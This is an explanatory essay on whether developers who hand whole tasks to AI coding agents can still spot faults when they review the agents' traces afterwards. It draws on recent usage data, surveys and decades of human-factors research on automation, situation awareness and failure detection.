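# Can people who no longer steer AI agents still judge their traces?

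## Agent traces and the people who review them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent reads files, runs commands and acts on the results, sometimes for hours, until it reports that the work is done. Software developers were the first to use agents in large numbers, so most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programming.

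The person who sets an agent's task is still responsible for the result. Early coding assistants needed someone to accept each suggestion or approve each command, but many developers now hand over the whole task and review the record afterwards. This is a concern because, in experiments, pilots, plant operators and other supervisors of automation often lost track of what a system was doing and got worse at noticing its failures once they stopped controlling it. Researchers call such people "out of the loop", meaning that they are responsible for a system but no longer take part in its moment-to-moment control. It is less clear that the same thing happens to people reading a finished record, because the record doesn't change and they can reread it.

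### What a trace contains

A trace is the record of an agent's run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also calls it a transcript or trajectory, and defines it to include the agent's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome. If an agent ends a run by reporting that it has booked a flight, that report is part of the trace, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

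In the invented trace below, a developer at an online shop has asked an agent to repair a sales report.

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | The monthly sales report counts some orders twice. Find the cause, fix it and make sure the tests pass. |
| 2 | Reasoning | An order that ships in two parcels probably appears twice, once for each parcel. |
| 3 | Tool call | Open the report script. |
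| 4 | Result | The script joins the list of orders to the list of parcels, then adds up the order totals. |
| 5 | Reasoning | Two rows with the same customer, date and amount must be the same order, so one of them can go. |
| 6 | Tool call | Edit the script to drop rows that match on customer, date and amount. |
| 7 | Tool call | Run the tests. |
| 8 | Result | 14 tests passed. |
| 9 | Summary | The double counting is fixed. Each order now appears once, and all tests pass. |

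The agent diagnosed the problem correctly in entry 2 but repaired it incorrectly. If a customer buys the same thing twice in one day, the new script discards one of the two orders. The agent should have matched rows on the order number. No test covers this case, so the mistake is a silent defect, meaning a fault that raises no error and passes the checks provided. A reviewer can find it in entry 5, but only by stopping to think about how customers behave, and the passing tests and confident summary give no reason to stop.

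Real traces are much longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, though some led to more than 100 actions. A typical session had about four such exchanges. Salerno, Gao and colleagues also point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that the reasoning shown in a trace is not necessarily all the reasoning the model did.

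### Steering, live monitoring and post hoc review

Steering means directing or approving the work step by step as it happens. Coding tools often use permission prompts for this. The agent stops before it runs a command or changes a file, and the developer allows or refuses the action. For example, a developer reads through the agent's proposed changes, notices a function call that the agent altered by mistake, rejects that change and goes on to the rest. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers steer an agent through 33 open issues in codebases they already knew. The participants resolved about half the issues, and those who worked through an issue piece by piece succeeded more often than those who handed it over all at once. The sample was small and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which current models have long overtaken, so the success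 rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

In live monitoring the developer lets the agent proceed without asking, watches the output and interrupts when something looks wrong. Post hoc review starts after the run has ended, when the reviewer judges the finished work and its trace together. (Salerno and colleagues take the term from an earlier interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who also listed constraints set in advance and joint planning as forms of oversight.)

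Steering, monitoring and post hoc review give a person different chances to catch the same fault. Someone steering the sales-report agent would have seen entry 6 as a question before the agent made the edit. Someone monitoring the agent might have seen entry 5 scroll past. The post hoc reviewer already has the test results and the summary when reading both entries.

Few developers oversee agents in only one way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. The 107 who answered the survey's questions on oversight could choose several answers. About 69% interrupt or redirect the agent as it works, 52% check the result once it has finished, 40% let it run with little active monitoring, and 31% review changes step by step.

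### How far developers have stepped back

Agent work has grown quickly. Agents opened more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that waits for someone to accept it.

Usage data from AI companies show how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. The researchers interpret this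 as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, which is consistent with the data. The median turn at the time lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for anyone to watch in full. But the longest 0.1% of turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

Step-by-step approval has since stopped being the normal setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on its main individual and team plans would start in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. By then users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. The approval rate does not prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and the company was making the case for a product change. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the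 agent proposed, so they were still exercising judgment, though much more on what to do than on how the agent did it. Anthropic also estimated that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session and about 20% of the execution decisions.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for its own agent, Codex, to count how many agents each user ran at once during a week in June. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two in parallel. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% ran five or more at some point, and nobody can steer five agents closely. The staff have unlimited use and know the models unusually well, so their habits suggest where practice may go rather than how most people work now. Tasks have also grown. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a quarter of sampled individual users had made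 at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours, though a model estimated the times and OpenAI calls the estimates directional.

Logs record clicks and durations but not how closely anybody looked. The best recent source on that is a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). It kept 203 of 583 submissions from users of coding agents, collected in August and September 2026, and excluded the rest as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or suspicious. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in eleven kinds of work, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Testing got a 4 or 5 from 53% of them and planning from 34%. But the kind of work explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while consistent differences in how much autonomy developers gave across tasks explained about 28%. The rest includes measurement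 error.

After delegating, 57% watched the output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. The survey asked about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that hold passwords, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. The researchers paired each of the eleven kinds of work with each type of action, and higher autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 pairs. The correlations were weak to moderate,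 from 0.16 to 0.43. Autonomy had no significant link with the use of safeguards such as restricted access, so developers who gave more autonomy did not make up for the lighter review that way.

The two questions may partly measure the same thing, because giving an agent autonomy more or less means not inspecting its every move. The researchers answer that if the questions were interchangeable, autonomy in documentation and research should also have been linked to approval habits, and it was not. The answers are also self-reports from a single point in time, and it is sensible to approve a familiar, harmless action without close review. The survey does establish that reviewing an agent's code carefully and reviewing its actions carefully are separate habits. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review,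 compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers review traces unevenly. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited agent actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% said they check the reasoning, logs or trajectory to understand what an agent did, and 42% admitted that they sometimes cut short or skip reading the reasoning because of time, fatigue or volume. Much of the gap between 20% and 67% is probably because glancing through a log during a session takes less effort than keeping and auditing one.

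Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened to the reviews of 228 developers in repositories without any agent activity, so the decline in checking probably came from some wider change in how people build software rather than from the agents.

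### What it means to judge well

All these figures count how often people look at traces. To measure how well people judge them, a researcher needs runs whose quality is already known, such as runs with planted faults, which are errors inserted to test or train reviewers. The researcher can then check whether reviewers catch the faulty runs, leave sound runs alone, and identify the step where the work went wrong, and whether their confidence matches their results.

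The first two belong together, because anyone can catch every fault by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the reviewer's skill from the reviewer's readiness to object. The hit rate is the share of faulty runs that the reviewer calls faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that the reviewer calls faulty. Two quantities follow:

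- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The model assumes that every run gives the reviewer some impression of faultiness, and that the reviewer objects when this impression passes a threshold. It also assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sound runs and one for faulty ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, and zero means guessing. The criterion is the position of the threshold. A positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to call work faulty, and a negative value means the reverse.

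A reviewer might catch 40% of faulty runs and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. After a warning about unreliable agents, the same reviewer might catch 60% and wrongly reject 22%. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a real gain in skill.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After the warning | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 |
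| If skill had improved | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The warning has made the reviewer more suspicious but no more skilled. In a batch of 100 runs with 20 faulty ones, the reviewer now catches 12 faults instead of 8, but rejects about 18 sound runs instead of 8, so the number of correct verdicts falls from 80 to about 74. The warning can still be worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is usually the case in security work. But if a study reported only that the share of faults caught rose from 40% to 60%, readers would mistake the reviewer's added suspicion for a success in training.

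Locating the fault matters because a reviewer can reject a faulty run for the wrong reason. A reviewer who rejects the sales report because the agent wrote too few tests scores a hit, but the wrong matching rule may well survive the next attempt. A researcher can measure fault location as the share of faulty runs in which the reviewer identifies the right entry, here entry 5.

Calibration is how closely a reviewer's confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated reviewer gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration matters because people ask for a second opinion on the runs they feel unsure about, so an overconfident reviewer will not ask for one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed that they fully understood what their agents do. This figure measures only their confidence, because there were no known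 answers to check their understanding against.

### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about post hoc review borrows from the older research on automation, and it has four premises.

1. Leaving control lowers situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next.
2. Leaving control also weakens monitoring skill, the learned ability to notice and diagnose faults in work done by a system.
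3. Post hoc review needs both.
4. The trace does not restore them.

If all four hold, people who no longer steer agents will be worse at judging the agents' traces than if they had kept steering.

The first premise concerns a single run and the second concerns months or years, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Reviewing is also a form of practice, which complicates the second premise. Someone who reads twenty traces a day and learns which verdicts were wrong might gain monitoring skill without ever steering.

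The third premise conflicts with ordinary code review, in which developers have always judged changes they neither wrote nor directed. Outsiders can evidently do this, but 59% of Wu and colleagues' respondents found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and half agreed that they sometimes approve agent code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

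The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because the analogy with pilots is weakest there. A pilot who takes back the controls has seconds to work out what the aircraft has been doing, while a reviewer has the whole record and as much time as the working day allows. In the sales-report example, the trace shows everything about the run itself, including which file the agent opened, what it inferred and what it changed. It doesn't supply the knowledge that this shop's customers often place the same order twice in a day, or the habit of distrusting a rule that treats similar rows as identical. People pick those up by working with the data, and may lose them when they stop.

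A reviewer who has the awareness and skill to spot a fault can still miss it through complacency, which means checking less than the failure rate and the stakes call for. The four premises predict a different problem, in which reviewers examine the trace but don't recognize the fault. A count of missed faults alone does not distinguish the two.

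## Losing awareness when the system takes over

The idea that people lose awareness when they stop controlling a system is much older than AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft.

Engineers often automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable. Bainbridge argued that engineers can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operators are left with an arbitrary set of tasks. The operators' main jobs are to check that the automatic controls are working and to take over when they aren't. But a person needs to be controlling the plant already to do either job well.

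An operator who takes over has to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge called this knowledge working storage. It consists mainly of conclusions the operator has already drawn from raw readings, such as what the process will do next and which actions it will need. Because these conclusions take time to form, she noted, manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time, and must either act on very little information or wait. She also argued that control skills and knowledge of the plant fade without use, which concerns the second premise.

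Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for at most about half an hour on a display where little happened. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can copy down a number without taking it in. Plants used computers because computers could decide faster, and from more variables, than people could, so nobody could check the decisions as they happened. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible, because operators could only judge whether the decisions seemed acceptable, using the same human judgment that the engineers had thought inadequate for the job.

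Much of Bainbridge's argument depends on time pressure, and she ended the paper by granting that people can be impressive problem solvers without it. Reviewers of a finished run are mostly free of time pressure, but they may still face the impossible task of judging decisions that the agent makes better than they do. Bainbridge thought that if people had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer would have to use methods they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagreed with a decision could not trace the steps back to where the disagreement began. An agent's written reasoning lets reviewers trace its steps in this way, though incompletely.

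In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and her own knowledge of control rooms. She did not run an experiment or measure how much awareness an operator loses.

### Three levels of awareness

To measure the loss, researchers first had to define what people were losing. The usual definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, though she had proposed it in 1988. She treats perceiving, understanding and foreseeing as three levels, which the invented sales-report run can illustrate:

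- Level 1: the developer notices that the agent edited the script to drop rows that match on customer, date and amount.
- Level 2: the developer realizes that the edit will also drop a genuine second order.
- Level 3: the developer expects the reported sales to come out too low, especially in months when many customers reorder the same product.

The higher levels of awareness depend on the lower ones, because nobody can understand an edit they have not noticed. But noticing an edit is not enough to understand it.

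Endsley's main example was the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali in Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to the Rozo radio beacon, which their map marked as R, so they entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew noticed more than a minute later and spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back toward Cali but kept descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Endsley described their confusion about the automation as a loss of Level 2 awareness. They knew their altitude, but nothing suggests they knew how close the ground was.

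The crash does not show how much of the confusion came from letting the computer fly, because the crew were also busy and short of time, and their main display showed no terrain. Endsley's accident statistics have a similar weakness. In a review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, she counted poor situation awareness as a major cause in 88% of those that involved human error. But accident analysts know how the flight ended, and most mistakes look like lapses of awareness in hindsight. The review also had no comparison group of crews who flew by hand.

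### An expert system that stopped working

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris compared five levels of control. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, an older kind of AI program that applies rules written to imitate a specialist. The levels differed in how much of the deciding the participants did themselves, and they have rough equivalents in work with agents.

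| Level of control | The person's part | Rough equivalent today |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Decides without help | Writing the code oneself |
| Decision support | Decides after seeing recommendations | Asking a chatbot for options |
| Consent | Approves the system's choice before it takes effect | Permission prompts |
| Veto | Can stop a choice that otherwise goes ahead | Live monitoring |
| Full automation | None | Handing over the whole task |

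Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked manually decided fastest and those under full automation slowest, with the intermediate levels in between. The researchers also measured awareness by asking participants about the situation, and the scores followed the same pattern. The loss was in Level 2 awareness, meaning that participants who had used the automation still knew the facts but understood less well what those facts meant for the decision.

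Endsley lists three ways automation can lower awareness: people watch less carefully, the system changes the feedback they receive, or they process information passively because somebody else is making the decisions. People who had stopped watching, or whose display had left something out, should have missed the facts themselves. But the participants had the facts, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. Making a decision forces a person to compare the options and work out what each fact implies, while someone watching a decision can take in the same facts without connecting them.

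If this explanation is right, it is a problem for trace review, because a trace mostly supplies facts. A reviewer could read that the agent dropped the matching rows, remember it accurately and still not think about the customer who orders twice. But Endsley and Kiris reached their explanation by elimination, and they tested people who had to act as soon as the system failed. Their participants might have connected the facts if they had gone back over the case afterwards. The performance loss was slower decisions, and speed matters less in post hoc review.

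Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a job close to the reviewer's. Their "passive information processor" observes what another person or a computer does, tries to understand it, and accepts or rejects it. They argue that people do this job badly because they no longer plan, choose between responses or carry anything out, and so lose track of how the process is changing. However, the passive information processor follows the process live and has to take control after rejecting an action, whereas someone who reviews a trace afterwards can reject the run and send it back.

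Other experiments do not always find the loss of awareness at Level 2. Zhang and Zhou had Chinese and European participants take a simulated coastal vessel along set routes in the Baltic Sea, sometimes by hand and sometimes on autopilot. Autopilot and high workload each lowered their awareness, and the two effects added up. The largest drop was at Level 3, the ability to predict what would happen next. This may be because steering a ship depends heavily on anticipating where it and nearby vessels will be. Whether the main loss was at Level 2 or Level 3, it affected how people understood or used the information more than whether they saw it.

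### Eighteen experiments taken together

Experiments like these are small, and by the early 2010s their results conflicted. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system was more automated if it had more authority or took over later stages of the work. The four stages were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

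The team expected more automation to improve performance while everything worked and to worsen it when the automation failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The team's results went in the expected direction.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
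|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is +1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. Tau therefore measures how consistently an outcome changed with automation, not how much it changed. An experiment in which automation delayed recovery by one second could count as much as one in which it delayed recovery by a minute.

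The evidence for a loss of awareness was weaker than the evidence for a loss of performance after a breakdown. Five of the 11 experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The team tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. With a two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, neither loss would have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

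They also used a broad measure of awareness. Some experiments measured it by questioning people directly, but in others the team inferred a loss of awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the system. People also follow wrong advice when they trust a system too much to check it, so the figure probably includes some complacency.

One of the two experiments in which awareness rose was Endsley's own. As Kaber and Endsley describe it, 30 students cleared colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the center, with ten levels of computer help. In some trials, the students took control for a minute at random moments. In others, the researchers froze the game at random moments and asked the students what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. Endsley developed this method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique.

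The students took longest to recover when the system had let them line up boxes in advance for it to process. Endsley considered these conditions the furthest out of the loop, and they resemble queuing up several jobs for an agent. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), the fuller account of this work, reports that awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove lost awareness, because people may know what is on the screen and still need time to start choosing and acting again.

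The trade-off was strongest when the system began to choose actions. Six experiments compared automation that only helped people gather or analyze information with automation that also chose or recommended what to do. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance, and both came from the same research group in Berlin.

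Onnasch and her colleagues thought that choosing an action helps people stay aware of the situation. They compared this to the well-known finding that people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read. Coding agents choose most actions and carry them out, but Anthropic estimates that users still make most of the planning decisions. If Onnasch and her colleagues are right, users should stay more aware of the plan than of its execution.

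Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and three used experts, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Expertise made no visible difference to the results, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

### The nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent years testing automation in nuclear control-room simulators, complained mainly about the shortage of experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they questioned whether the existing data could guide the design of complex workplaces at all. Their own results had led them to this view. In their 2018 talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they list simulator studies going back to 1997, on subjects such as trust, types of automation and automated procedures. In the subtitle, they call four of these studies steps on "the road to disillusionment".

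Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect itself in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Expert operators did realistic work in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The details here come from Wickens and colleagues, who are critics of the study. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerized procedure system. They worked either manually or with one of three higher degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. During the exercise, a valve failed to close, and the crews had to recognize the problem and deal with it.

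Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and their awareness was better on the researchers' measure. Only the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, with more out-of-the-loop problems reported as the degree of automation rose. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight and concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

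Wickens and his colleagues objected that the lumberjack effect concerns mistakes or breakdowns in the automation, whereas in this study a valve in the plant broke and the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage faults might well make them better at it when the system itself doesn't fail.

This objection is especially important for trace review. The control-room study resembles a developer using an agent to find a bug that somebody else wrote, where more automation may simply help. The study did not test what happens when the agent introduces the bug and the developer has to find a fault in the work of the system they are relying on.

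The critics also disputed the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important different readings were in a given state of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Good answers may therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant, which experienced operators have whether or not they are in control. This seriously weakens the claim that awareness improved, at least if awareness means knowing what is happening at the moment.

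Their other objections are weaker here. They pointed out that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in how well crews handled the failure. That is a good reason not to treat the result as proof of no effect, but it does not explain why awareness went up. They also noted that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off. This matters to a designer weighing benefits against drawbacks, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the drawbacks exist. And they thought the operators' ratings deserved more weight. The ratings do show that professionals can feel out of the loop, but these professionals handled the failure equally well at every degree of automation.

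Wickens and his colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis included few real operators. They called it an open question whether its findings apply to complex workplaces, and that is still unresolved. Later critics have repeated the complaints about method, and one commentator has recommended Bayesian statistics, which, unlike an ordinary non-significant result, can estimate how strongly the data support the absence of an effect.

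Laboratory experiments can make the automation itself fail and compare many conditions, but their participants usually learned the task shortly beforehand. Such people know little about the system except what they pick up by operating it, so they may lose more when they stop. The control-room crews had years of training and worked with colleagues, which may have protected them from losing awareness. But the researchers tested them on a different kind of failure, with a measure that may have missed the loss.

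### How far the first premise reaches

The evidence supports a moderate version of the first premise. People who hand over decisions to automation often understand the situation less well and recover more slowly when the automation fails. This loss does not always occur, and the meta-analysis could not estimate its size, so we cannot tell from this evidence what share of faults reviewers would miss.

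The evidence is strongest for novices doing short tasks in a laboratory, and is thin and contested for experienced professionals. Developers who use agents fall between these groups. Many are expert programmers, but an agent can quickly produce a lot of code they have never worked with. Their expertise may protect them from losing awareness when the agent changes a system they know well, but less so when it builds something new.

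None of the experiments tested how well people review work afterwards. They measured what people knew during the task, or how quickly and how well they acted once something had failed. In the navigation experiment and the box game, people also knew when they had to take over, because the system stopped helping or handed back control. A reviewer gets no such signal from a silent defect and has to discover that there is a fault.

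## Gaining and losing the skill of spotting failures

Situation awareness applies to one run at one moment, while monitoring skill carries over to runs the person has not seen yet. A developer can be fully aware of what an agent did but lack the skill to see what is wrong with it.

The second premise is that people lose monitoring skill when they stop controlling a system. Experienced people might lose it through disuse, and beginners who never take control might fail to develop it. For either to happen, people must learn something about a system's failures by controlling it that they don't learn by watching it.

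### Learning by controlling

In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens (1978) trained 18 students to detect failures in a simple tracking system. A target moved across a small screen, and the task was to keep a cursor on it while random disturbances pushed the cursor away. Controllers did this with a joystick, while monitors watched a simulated autopilot do it.

The system failed about five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial. Normally the joystick mostly set the cursor's speed, but after a failure it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, so whoever was steering had to think much further ahead. The computer introduced failures only while the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor might have jumped and given the failure away. When participants noticed a failure, they pulled a trigger that returned the system to normal. If they missed it, the system recovered by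 itself after six seconds.

Each student took part for six days, and two of the three groups changed roles halfway through.

| Group | Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers first | Controlling | Monitoring |
| Monitors first | Monitoring | Controlling |
| Monitors throughout | Monitoring | Monitoring |

Kessel and Wickens measured accuracy as the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. The area runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection and, like d′, separates skill from readiness to report a failure. They multiplied the area by ten and subtracted the average detection time in seconds, so that a good score required both accuracy and speed.

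In the first three days, controllers detected failures faster and more accurately than monitors. The second half of the experiment tested whether controlling only helps at the time or also leaves a lasting skill. Students who had controlled first were better monitors than students who were monitoring for the first time. Familiarity with the laboratory doesn't explain the difference, because students who monitored throughout gained no measurable benefit in the second half from their first three days.

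Skill did not transfer from monitoring to controlling. Students who had monitored first had a small advantage on their first day of testing as controllers, but it disappeared by the next day. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) reports the same one-way transfer. Its design and number of participants also match, so it is probably a fuller account of the same experiment rather than a replication.

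Their explanation is that people detect a failure by comparing what a system does with what they expect it to do. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, had argued that controllers form more precise expectations because they know what they put into the system and see what comes out. A controller can also try something to see how the system reacts. A monitor sees the cursor move but can't easily tell whether the autopilot or a disturbance moved it.

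Trace reviewers are somewhat better off than these monitors. A trace records each action next to its result, so reviewers don't have to guess which action caused which result, and they can often run the finished code on their own inputs. But they did not choose the actions, so they never had to commit to a prediction.

The experiment also bears on whether people can learn to monitor by monitoring. Kessel and Wickens told the students after every trial how well they had detected failures, which is more feedback than most trace reviewers get. Monitors improved from one day to the next, but three days of monitoring with feedback gave them no head start in the following three. However, three days is a short time, and telling reviewers which faults they missed and why is more useful than giving them a score.

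The result looks less secure beside the 1977 experiment, in which five student pilots served as both monitors and controllers. On trials with no additional task, they caught about 69% of failures on average as monitors and 48% as controllers, with false-alarm rates of 14% and 12%. They were consistently slower but slightly more accurate as monitors, and accuracy matters more than speed in review after the fact.

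Kessel and Wickens found that monitors performed almost identically in the two experiments, although the 1977 monitors had also spent time controlling the system and the new monitors in 1978 never had. If controlling teaches people to monitor, the 1977 monitors should have done better. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in the amount of practice and the size of the display. Still, the evidence for transfer comes largely from one experiment with six people in each group.

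### Cues from the hand

People who control a cursor with a joystick have information that people who only watch it lack. When the cursor starts to respond differently, they begin to compensate, often before they realize anything has changed, and they can feel the difference in their own movements. Wickens and Kessel used proprioception, the sense of one's own position, movement and effort, to explain why controllers were faster. If they were right, the advantage of controlling might not apply to reviewing traces, because an agent's edits give people no physical feedback.

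Wickens and Kessel later tested this explanation by changing the joystick, in an experiment described in *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection. Some participants used a joystick with 520 grams of resistance, and others used one with none. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people using the joystick without resistance detected failures just as well. However, they could still feel where their hand was and how it was moving, so the experiment ruled out only the feeling of resistance as the explanation.

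The transfer result answers the objection better. Students who moved from controlling to monitoring could no longer move the cursor with a joystick, but they still did better than new monitors, so they must have learned something they could use with their eyes alone. Kessel and Wickens also concluded that monitors who had experience of controlling relied on different visual cues from those who did not, so controlling had apparently taught them what to look for.

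People reviewing traces would need this kind of skill. A developer who has repaired many sales reports by hand might go straight to the rule that decides whether two rows are the same order, while one who has only watched agents repair them might look first at the tests. But the students learned one small system that failed in only one way. Agents can fail in far more ways, and no experiment has established that cues learned from one kind of software fault help with another kind.

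### When monitors do better

*Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) found that pilots detected failures faster when they were not in control. According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view of the ground. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its descent, both or neither, and the researchers varied the wind. On some approaches, a fault pushed the aircraft off its path. Pilots noticed these faults significantly sooner when the autopilot was controlling the affected direction. They missed some faults when flying by hand but none when the autopilot was flying.

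One likely reason is workload, which the researchers measured by giving the pilots a second task and timing their responses. Workload was lowest when the pilots only monitored the approach and highest when they flew it themselves. A pilot working hard to keep the aircraft steady has less attention left for signs of a failure.

Workload is only part of the explanation. Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of being in control, and found that being in control mattered more. Detection time also did not rise steadily with workload.

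The type of failure may also be part of the explanation. In the tracking experiments, the system began to respond differently to steering, which is easiest to discover directly by steering. In the landing experiment, the aircraft drifted off course, which anyone could see on the instruments. A pilot flying by hand in gusty wind constantly corrects small drifts and may correct the one caused by the fault without recognizing it. A drift is more surprising when an autopilot is supposed to be holding the course.

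*The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) summarizes a similar rule that Curry and Ephrath had themselves proposed. They expected monitors to detect failures sooner if steering takes a lot of attention, if the controller adapts slowly to changes, or if the signs of failure are faint compared with the normal disturbances. The engineer William Rouse later suggested that controlling helps when it supplies useful cues and leaves people enough attention to use them. Gawron considers this a plausible way to reconcile the results.

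By these rules, reviewing a run afterwards could have an advantage over steering it. Someone who approves an agent's commands one at a time may be too busy with them to question the plan, while a reviewer can consider the whole run. The faulty matching rule in the sales report is visible in the trace, like drift on an instrument, so a reviewer can see it without being in control.

Monitoring still takes effort. In a later experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Gawron describes, monitors detected failures less well while doing mental arithmetic, but a second steering task did not affect them. Controllers had more trouble with the steering task. Micalizzi likewise found that failure detection competed with a memory task when that task became harder to perceive, but not when it became harder to respond to. Monitoring therefore seems to use the same mental resources as reading and thinking,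 so a developer who reviews one agent's trace while planning work for another may miss more failures.

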